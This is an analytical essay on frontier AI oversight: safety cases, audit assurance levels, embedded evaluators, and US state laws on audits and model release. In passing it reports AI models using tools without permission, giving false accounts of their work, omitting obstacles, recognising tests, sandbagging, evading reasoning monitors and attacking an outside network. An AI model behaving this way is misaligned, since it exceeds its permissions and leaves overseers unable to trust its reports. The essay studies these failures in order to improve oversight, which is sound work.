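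OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and everyone on the approval list works for OpenAI. The commentator thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, and doubts that even the full list would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

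OpenAI has since described a wider arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Under it, a model passes from research to internal use and then to external use, with a safety review before each move. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions. Four outside organisations also agreed in November to assess parts of OpenAI's training and internal use, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

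In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's guardrails. Some commentators doubted that the request was compatible with the First Amendment.

### Whether earlier checks need constant inspection

The main practical objection is that training has no natural moment for an audit, because a model in training, unlike a finished one, keeps changing. An auditor who approves the run in the first week can't know what the model will be able to do in the tenth.

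Regular inspection visits would be a poor answer. If an inspector stopped a twelve-week run for three days every fortnight, the five stops would add 15 days, yet the model would still train for two weeks at a time with no inspector present. An agent that found a gap in the network would need much less time than that to exploit it. By comparison, OpenAI says its central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order.

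An outsider could inspect the controls instead of watching the training. Before the run, the inspector would check whether the barriers hold, whether the monitor covers every action and who can stop the work. During the run, serious alerts would go to the inspector automatically, and some would halt the run until a person outside the research team had reviewed them. If that rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, the evaluation would have stopped weeks before the breach. The pilot review by METR and Redwood Research suggests that outsiders can find flaws in such controls.

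This answers much of the objection but not all of it. If minor alerts also stopped the work, researchers would be interrupted constantly and have good reason to make the monitor less sensitive. The monitor also has to improve as the model does. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some checks on its written reasoning, so an approval based on last year's model may be of little use. A regulator would also have to learn about a training run from the developer or the data centre's operator, whereas a product launch is public.

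### Whether the withheld model shows self-regulation working

OpenAI gave up a planned launch during a close race with Anthropic, though no law required it to. It then went about seven weeks without a new top model, roughly as long as the median leader stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. Fazl Barez, who leads the AI governance initiative at Oxford's Martin School, called it "great news that companies are willing to stop a release", but he also wanted independent oversight. Defenders of voluntary rules can fairly say that the company's staff found a problem and its leaders acted on it, probably faster than an agency would have.

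But GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, which included using tools without permission and then giving a false account of its work, would have hurt OpenAI's own customers. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on CNBC that withholding it was a normal decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. Commercial interest and safety both favored withholding the model, so the case is weak evidence of what a company does when they conflict. A better test would be a model that customers want and that mostly endangers other people. GPT-6 Astra was closer to that, and OpenAI released it with restrictions 27 days after first warning that it might be Critical.

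Critics can also reply that nobody outside the company could verify its standard for release. Suppose a company privately decides to release a model only if it misreports its work in fewer than 2 percent of tasks. One version scores 4 percent, and the company withholds it. The next scores 3 percent, but a rival is gaining customers, so the company raises the limit to 3.5 percent and releases it. Outsiders could not tell that the company had raised its limit rather than fixed the problem.

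There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, it withheld GPT-6.1 partly for misreporting its work, then released a model that failed to mention obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra had. The two faults may differ in kind or severity, but outsiders can't compare them without GPT-6.1's scores. Even published scores would need careful interpretation, because GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The release also came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

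OpenAI can loosen or tighten its requirements without outside approval, and its framework lets it adjust them when a competitor releases a risky system. The company tightened its requirements after July, and GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed the earlier ones.

OpenAI was more open about GPT-6.2. It published unfavourable results in the system card, and UK AISI tested the model despite September reports that OpenAI would not give the institute new models. The public therefore knows much more about GPT-6.2, which passed, than about GPT-6.1, which failed. Publishing GPT-6.1's alignment scores and the limits it missed would do OpenAI little harm, since the model isn't for sale, and would let outsiders check whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard.

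## What a frontier AI audit can show, and what its absence shows

An auditor with access to OpenAI's test records could find out whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. No outsider appears to have done such an audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed plan for audits of this depth and wrote that frontier AI auditing as they defined it did not yet exist. Whether the lack of an audit should count against a developer depends on what an audit could have shown and whether the developer could have got one.

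### An audit of the whole company

Miles Brundage published the plan when he launched AVERI, a new organisation devoted to AI auditing. He previously led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models and would gain work if audits became more common.

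They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the company's risks. An auditor might approve the flagship chatbot while engineers use a riskier prototype in-house, as OpenAI's engineers did before the July break-in. The company might connect the audited model to a new tool a week later, and components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Even if the public product is well defended, thieves might copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded data centre.

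An auditor would examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware and what it uses that hardware for, and how people inside the company make decisions. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and harms from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. The plan applies to companies that keep their model weights private.

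Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and other events when they happen, and monitor fast-changing software automatically. A finding would lapse once the conditions it was based on changed. Frequent updates would be less of a problem than under drug-style approval, because a new version would not restart the whole audit.

### The four assurance levels

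Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much readers can rely on an audit. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions, some internal documents, key staff | Anything the company conceals, and gaps between its documents and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
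| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

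At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns some of the company's tests, compares written procedures with what staff do, and checks that customers get the same model the auditor examined. At AAL-3 the auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them. At AAL-4 the auditor, like an arms control inspector, assumes the company will cheat if it can.

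Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The latter group might include any company that, in the past year, had produced a system no more than three months behind the best. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. METR received the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a later Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. One fault was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of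 risk. METR showed that the company's case for its models' safety was weak, though not that the models were dangerous. Testing the models alone could not have revealed that weakness.

Brundage and colleagues do not ask for release to depend on an audit. One of their sample AAL-2 findings is that a company followed its own release gate, so the auditor would check the company's process but not approve the release. They want governments buying AI for fields such as health and defence to demand audits. They leave open whether the law should require audits of every frontier developer, because a mandate might burden innovators without making anyone much safer.

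The auditor's fee would hardly matter to a large developer, but the delay would cost far more, because an AAL-2 audit takes months and a leading model usually stays ahead for only weeks. Requiring a new AAL-2 audit of every model before release would therefore be very expensive. A shorter review of each release might be enough if the auditors already knew the company.

### The burden-of-proof argument

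The claim that a missing audit is itself a safety failure can rest on an argument about who has to prove what:

1. A frontier model could seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Anyone who wants to expose others to such a risk should first show that it is acceptably low.
3. The developer's word is not enough, because it profits from release and outsiders can't check its evidence.
4. An independent audit is the best available way to check that evidence.
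5. A developer that releases an unaudited model has therefore failed in its duty to the public, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

On this view, the failure is the decision to release a system without an audit. An airline that skips a brake inspection has failed in its duty even if the brakes are fine. Frances Kelsey applied the same principle at the FDA when she refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe.

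Supporters of release by default reject step 2. Most new products expose strangers to some risk, and society usually allows their sale and makes the sellers pay for the damage. A supporter of audits can reply that the duty applies only to severe harm, which a developer may be unable to pay for, and that it requires low risk rather than zero risk. But someone then has to decide how low the risk must be, and there is no agreed figure for AI.

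Developers partly concede step 3. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots". Step 4 is probably the weakest. If auditors miss most serious flaws, a developer can't meet its burden by hiring one, and the argument becomes a reason to withhold the model or find better evidence. Government testers might also be able to do the job without a private auditor.

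A shortage of auditors doesn't defeat the argument. It excuses a developer for not having an audit, but not for releasing the model without one, since the developer could wait. People lose the model's benefits during the wait, though, and someone who gives that loss enough weight may conclude that step 2 is too demanding when no auditor is available.

### When a missing audit is evidence of danger

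People may also hold a missing audit against a developer because they suspect it has something to hide. Whether they should depends on how often safe developers go without audits too. Let u be the chance that a developer is unsafe before anyone knows whether it has had an audit. Let b be the chance that an unsafe developer goes unaudited, and a the chance that a safe one does. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

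P(unsafe | no audit) = ub / [ub + (1 − u)a]

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 10 are unsafe. If 80 percent of the unsafe developers and 20 percent of the safe ones go unaudited, the unaudited group contains 8 unsafe developers and 18 safe ones. An unaudited developer then has a 31 percent chance (8 in 26) of being unsafe, roughly triple the 10 percent chance for the group as a whole.

| Situation | u | b | a | P(unsafe \| no audit) |
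|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most safe developers get audits | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 31% |
| No auditors to be had for most developers | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 10% |
| Nearly every safe developer gets an audit | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Unsafe developers are rare | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4% |

A missing audit is evidence of danger only if a safe developer could easily have gotten one. If auditors are so scarce that safe and unsafe developers go without audits equally often, the probability that a system is unsafe stays at 10 percent. The burden-of-proof argument doesn't require audits to be easy to get, because it concerns what the developer has shown, not what can be inferred from a missing audit.

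Safe developers may also avoid audits because they fear lawsuits, as New York employers did, or leaks. In 2026 attackers stole an access key to public models from METR and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. b will be high only if unsafe developers suspect that they are unsafe. A careless company that believes its model is safe may invite auditors as readily as a careful one.

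The reason an audit is missing therefore matters. Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The formula supports this, since a company with nothing to hide has less reason to refuse. If three auditors turn a developer away because they are fully booked, the missing audit is not the same evidence against the developer, which can publish their replies. But if the developer offered them only one week and no documents, it is partly responsible for the shortage of available auditors.

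A missing audit can also become stronger evidence over time that a developer is unsafe. If customers distrust unaudited developers, safe developers have more reason to seek audits, so fewer of them go without one.

### What a clean report is worth

An audit that finds nothing also leaves some doubt. If there is the same 10 percent chance that something is seriously wrong, and the auditor catches 60 percent of serious flaws and raises false alarms on 10 percent of sound systems, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious flaw to about 5 percent. The chance falls to about 2 percent if the auditor catches 80 percent of serious flaws, but only to about 8 percent if the auditor catches 30 percent.

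Models can recognise tests, and may then behave better than they would with customers or deliberately do badly to seem less capable. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months from very sophisticated scheming to undermine audits. Eight months later, GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to. Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the model could still notice that it was being tested.

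Tests can also be too easy or too short. Astra's perfect score on known software flaws showed that it could do every task in the test, but not how much more it could do. An auditor who sets day-long tasks can't learn whether a model could carry out a month-long attack, and a month-long task barely fits into an AAL-1 audit.

Outside evaluators also have limited time and access. They have rarely had more than a few weeks, and often only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. Some have also struggled with strict limits on the number of questions, software faults, and models that the developer changed partway through. In the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring last summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks, under escort. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received a 61-page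 account and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

Two people still found several serious weaknesses in those three weeks. Brief access can therefore reveal problems, but it can't rule out others. Readers also need to know what the company redacted. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could at least state that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

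### Who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as a warning about auditors who depend on their clients. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Under rules in other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to independence. This limit is hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few companies. An auditor with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17 percent of its fees from each.

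Letting a company choose its auditor may do as much damage as letting it pay the auditor. Suppose three auditors catch 80, 60 and 40 percent of serious flaws. If the company picks the one that catches the fewest, a model with a clean report has a 7 percent chance of a serious flaw, compared with about 5 percent if the auditor is picked at random. It is worse if the company can secretly repeat audits and publish only the best result. With three independent audits that each catch 60 percent of flaws, a company with a flawed model would get a clean report 78 percent of the time, up from 40 percent with one audit. Publicly registering each audit before it starts would prevent this.

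With pooled funding, developers would no longer pay their auditors directly. They would pay a levy into a common fund, and a regulator or industry body would pay the auditors from it. But if developers still chose their auditors, strict auditors would still lose work, so the regulator or industry body would also have to assign auditors, perhaps at random among those with the right skills and no conflict of interest. Random assignment would accomplish little if only two auditors were qualified. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money when an auditor misses a danger.

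A licensing body could remove the worst auditors. In the example, excluding the auditor that catches 40 percent would raise the average to 70 percent. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that accredits auditors, inspects their work and can revoke their credentials, modelled on the one that oversees US company auditors. That overseer has repeatedly criticised financial auditors for box-ticking, so licensing does not guarantee good work. Brundage and colleagues call the evidence on alternative payment models limited and recommend none, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) still described the funding of evaluators as an unanswered question.

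### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

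Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. There is no evidence that Faculty has been lenient, but Arthur Andersen also had other business with Enron while auditing it.

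More substantial agreements followed. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic and on thezvi for OpenAI.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
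| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models covertly work against their developer | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it separately |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
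| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and METR can publicly question any redaction. METR's depth of access looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, while Transluce's six-week engagement looks more like AAL-1. No known term in any of these agreements lets an evaluator delay a release.

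thezvi wrote that OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise, but welcomed them as a start. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and can speak only to some staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is a central part of an audit.

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

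Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said METR's team was too small, though he preferred it to no team at all. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with decades of established procedure.

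### Internal auditors

Companies can also set up an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that internal auditors could fill this role.

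An audit can examine the model, the systems around it, or the company's governance. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, cost the most, and are the most likely to delay a release. Findings about governance last longest but reveal less about what the model can do. An audit of the surrounding systems can test whether anyone acts on an alarm. Such an audit at OpenAI might have shown before June how easily on-call staff could let a test continue after a serious alert.

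Internal auditors see more than outsiders and pose less risk of leaks, but the company employs them. Brundage and colleagues don't consider them independent enough to give credible assurance by themselves. Gomez and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. That could make an outside audit quicker, because the evidence would already be organized when the auditor arrived. The compromise wouldn't satisfy step 3 of the burden-of-proof argument if the public still had to take the company's word for the result.

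### How many auditors there are

About ten organisations could now do part of a frontier audit. Eight are private: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Redwood Research, SecureBio, Goodfire, Faculty and Irregular, which specialises in cyber tests. The other two are UK AISI and its US counterpart. This rough count covers organisations that have tested frontier models or agreed to work inside a developer, but not research groups that might join them.

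Far fewer organizations could lead an AAL-2 audit of a whole company. METR is the best candidate, given its access at Anthropic and its earlier work across four developers. Apollo Research and UK AISI might be able to lead one with specialist help, so a fair estimate is one to three.

The field has grown quickly from a small base. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described it as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would pay for about 70 audits at the lowest AAL-2 price if METR spent it all on audits, so experienced people are probably scarcer than money.

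In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the whole specialised workforce, including government institutes, was a few hundred people. Placing a resident team of six at each of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks would take 72 people, which seems feasible. If Krell is right and each company needs, say, 30, the total would be 360, or roughly everyone in the field.

Companies also decide how much of the available auditing capacity they use. UK AISI had over 100 technical staff in January, yet in September OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to withhold new models from it. A developer that refuses a qualified examiner can't fairly say it lacks an audit because examiners are scarce.

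## US state laws on audits and the release of frontier models

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the law won't stop them from releasing a model if the audit is bad or never happens. California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, which combined yearly audits with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state laws on frontier models passed between that veto and the Illinois law mostly require developers to publish information and report incidents.

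### What SB 1047 would have required

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

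The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have barred the developer from using the model internally, except for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, so its engineers could not have used such a model to write the company's code. The evaluation exception might have covered tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the bill's other duties of care would still have applied.

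No official would have had to approve a release. Developers would have made the assessment and applied the ban themselves, and the courts would have enforced it. A developer would have had up to 30 days after the first release to send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance. The outside audit would have been due once a year from January 2026, whatever the release schedule, so a model could have been on sale for months before an auditor examined how the company had handled it.

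Under the bill, an attorney general who believed that a developer had broken the law could have asked a court for an injunction ordering it to stop. The attorney general could also have sought a penalty, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $100 million and $300 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing to train.

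### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom objected that the bill would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). On this reasoning, a small model that helps run a power grid may need closer scrutiny than a large one that drafts emails.

Where a model is deployed is a poor guide to how it will be misused, however. Someone could use a general-purpose chatbot to attack a hospital even if the chatbot had no high-risk customers. Size only determined which models the bill covered. The release ban depended on risk, so a developer could still have sold a large, harmless model after doing the required tests and paperwork. Newsom's objection is stronger when applied to the models the bill left out, because a small but dangerous model would have escaped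 the ban completely.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of risks ranging from misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. Supporters of the bill could argue that if the people building these systems feared such outcomes, the companies should not be free to release whatever they liked.

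Fortune (2024) reported before the vote that opposition was loudest in Silicon Valley. Developers had reason to worry about the word "unreasonable". A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered, among other things, how its safety protocol compared with those of similar companies. A judge could have disagreed, months later, with a developer's honest conclusion that its model was safe enough.

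The ban posed a further difficulty for companies that publish their model weights, because it took account of harm from modified copies of a model, including copies whose safeguards someone else had removed. Supporters of the bill argued that these copies should be included because published weights are just as dangerous whoever removes the safeguards.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

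A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols publicly (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the law also creates a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers and creates a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce. It requires no outside audit and does not ban unsafe releases.

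SB 53 still determines which models it covers mainly by the amount of computing used to train them, an approach Newsom had criticised. Perhaps he thought this was an acceptable basis for requiring developers to publish documents but not for a ban.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed, it would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. The legislature later amended the act and probably removed the ban. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) lists the duties common to the amended act and SB 53 as transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. DLA Piper (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance except for the Illinois audits. Illinois does not ban unsafe releases,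 so if New York still did, both law firms would have missed a major difference.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The law requires audits of developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test applies to the whole company, so it can cover a new model that has not earned anything yet. The audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

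From January 2028, these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and how it manages the risks of internal use. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The company sends the state's emergency management agency a summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months, which gives officials some information about models that are never released to the public.

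The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. The company must give the auditor the materials it reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

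The Illinois act requires the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The company may also redact the version it gives officials, whereas SB 1047 would have entitled the attorney general to the full report on request. SB 1047 would also have let the state fine auditors who recklessly broke the audit rules, but the Illinois act has no fine for auditors.

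Under one clause of the Illinois act, from January 2027 no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This resembles a deployment gate, but the statement identifies the company's offices, owners and contacts, and doesn't have to include anything about the safety of the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

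### A release in March and a bad audit in November

A hypothetical large developer has a framework that promises two rounds of safety tests before any release. On 1 March 2028 it launches a new model after only one round, to avoid a delay. It publishes a transparency report the same day, as Illinois requires. Its auditor later finds that the company skipped the second round and delivers a report on 15 November. The company must publish the summary and redacted report by 15 December and send the redacted report to the attorney general and the emergency management agency.

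The attorney general can then sue the company for failing to follow its framework and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company had claimed in its transparency report that both rounds took place, that could be a second violation, with a penalty of up to $3 million if the court treated it as a subsequent violation. For a company earning $65 billion a year, as Anthropic was by July 2026, the combined maximum of $4 million is about half an hour's revenue.

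The model can stay on sale, because the act does not require the company to withdraw it and does not let the attorney general or the agency order a withdrawal. The company might withdraw it voluntarily, perhaps because customers have read the audit. The act also leaves other legal remedies in place, so the attorney general might seek a court order under another law, for example by arguing that the company had deceived its customers. That would be a separate case with its own requirements of proof.

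Illinois can fine the developer but can't use this act to stop it from offering the model. On the same facts, the outcome under SB 1047 would have been almost the reverse. Skipping the tests would have broken the developer's duty to implement its protocol as written. If the model had harmed nobody and posed no imminent threat, the developer would have faced no civil penalty, but the attorney general could have asked a court to order it to stop offering the model.

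If the developer had never hired an auditor, the maximum fine for a first violation would again be $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate access to a company costs at least that much, so in the first year paying the fine could cost less than hiring an auditor. Failing to get an audit is therefore an offence in Illinois even if the model is harmless, but it is not grounds for withholding the model.

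The act also sets no deadline for the audit report, although developers must hire an auditor every year. A company that hires one in December 2028 may have nothing to publish until well into 2029.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors. From January 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors registered with the state to check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.

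SB 813 adds a higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "effectively super-auditors" that could assess whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

Neither law requires a developer to get an audit before doing business in California. According to Mondaq, an audit can help a company limit its legal liability for harm, which gives it some reason to pay for one. A third California law, SB 1119, signed the day after the other two, does require independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

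Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the state can't expect industry to "grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create rules specific to California while national and international standards were still developing. The concern is reasonable because very few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and registering separately in many states would take up their time. But registering in California mostly involves supplying business details, certifications and written procedures, so doing so in one state should not burden them much.

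Illinois requires audits of frontier developers but leaves each company to find a competent auditor. California will register auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire them. California's register concerns compliance with California law, so it probably won't apply to audits under the Illinois act, even if both the auditor and the developer are in San Francisco.

| Law | Who it covers | Outside audit | What becomes public | Effect of a missing or bad audit on release |
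|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (never took effect) | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations and $100m | Yearly | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Not automatic, but the attorney general could seek an injunction |
| SB 53, California | Large frontier developers | Not required | Safety framework and transparency reports | None |
| RAISE Act, New York (amended) | Large frontier developers | Not required | Much the same as SB 53 | None |
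| SB 315, Illinois | Developers above 10^26 calculations and $500m revenue | Yearly from 2028 | The same, plus an audit summary and redacted report | None, but fines of up to $1m, then $3m |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Auditors | Optional | Details of registered auditors | None |

California may go further. On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward some deadlines in SB 813 and AB 1405 by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch" for AI.

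### Florida's request for a court order

Florida is trying to halt ChatGPT's development through a lawsuit instead of a frontier AI law. In June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). On 28 September he asked the court for a temporary injunction. He has argued that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

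The motion asks the judge to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval", in the words of WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). It also asks the judge to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting the product's safety. The ban on development would apply earlier than a release gate, so it could cover internal prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face. But the terms reported so far don't specify who would give the approval or what standard a model would have to meet. A judge who granted the request would have to specify both for OpenAI to know how to comply.

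Uthmeier relied partly on Altman's calls to slow the industry down. He called the motion "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it", as quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). This overstates what OpenAI had endorsed, because the company has asked for common rules for all frontier developers and the injunction would bind only OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and was willing to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry.

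The judge had not ruled when FOX 13 reported the filing in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so it seems unlikely that an order was in force by then.

### Whether a yearly audit comes too late

A yearly audit lets an outsider examine a company without delaying its products. Because a company's procedures change more slowly than its models, one audit can be useful for several releases. Yearly audits also make better use of scarce auditors. If twelve companies each released four models a year, auditors would have to do 48 reviews to cover every release, compared with 12 yearly audits.

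An obvious objection to annual audits is that they may come after the harm. If a company spreads its releases evenly over the year and receives one audit report at the end, the average model will have been on sale for six months when the report arrives. Many of the models it covers will already have successors. If one of them had helped somebody make a weapon in April, the report could only explain what went wrong.

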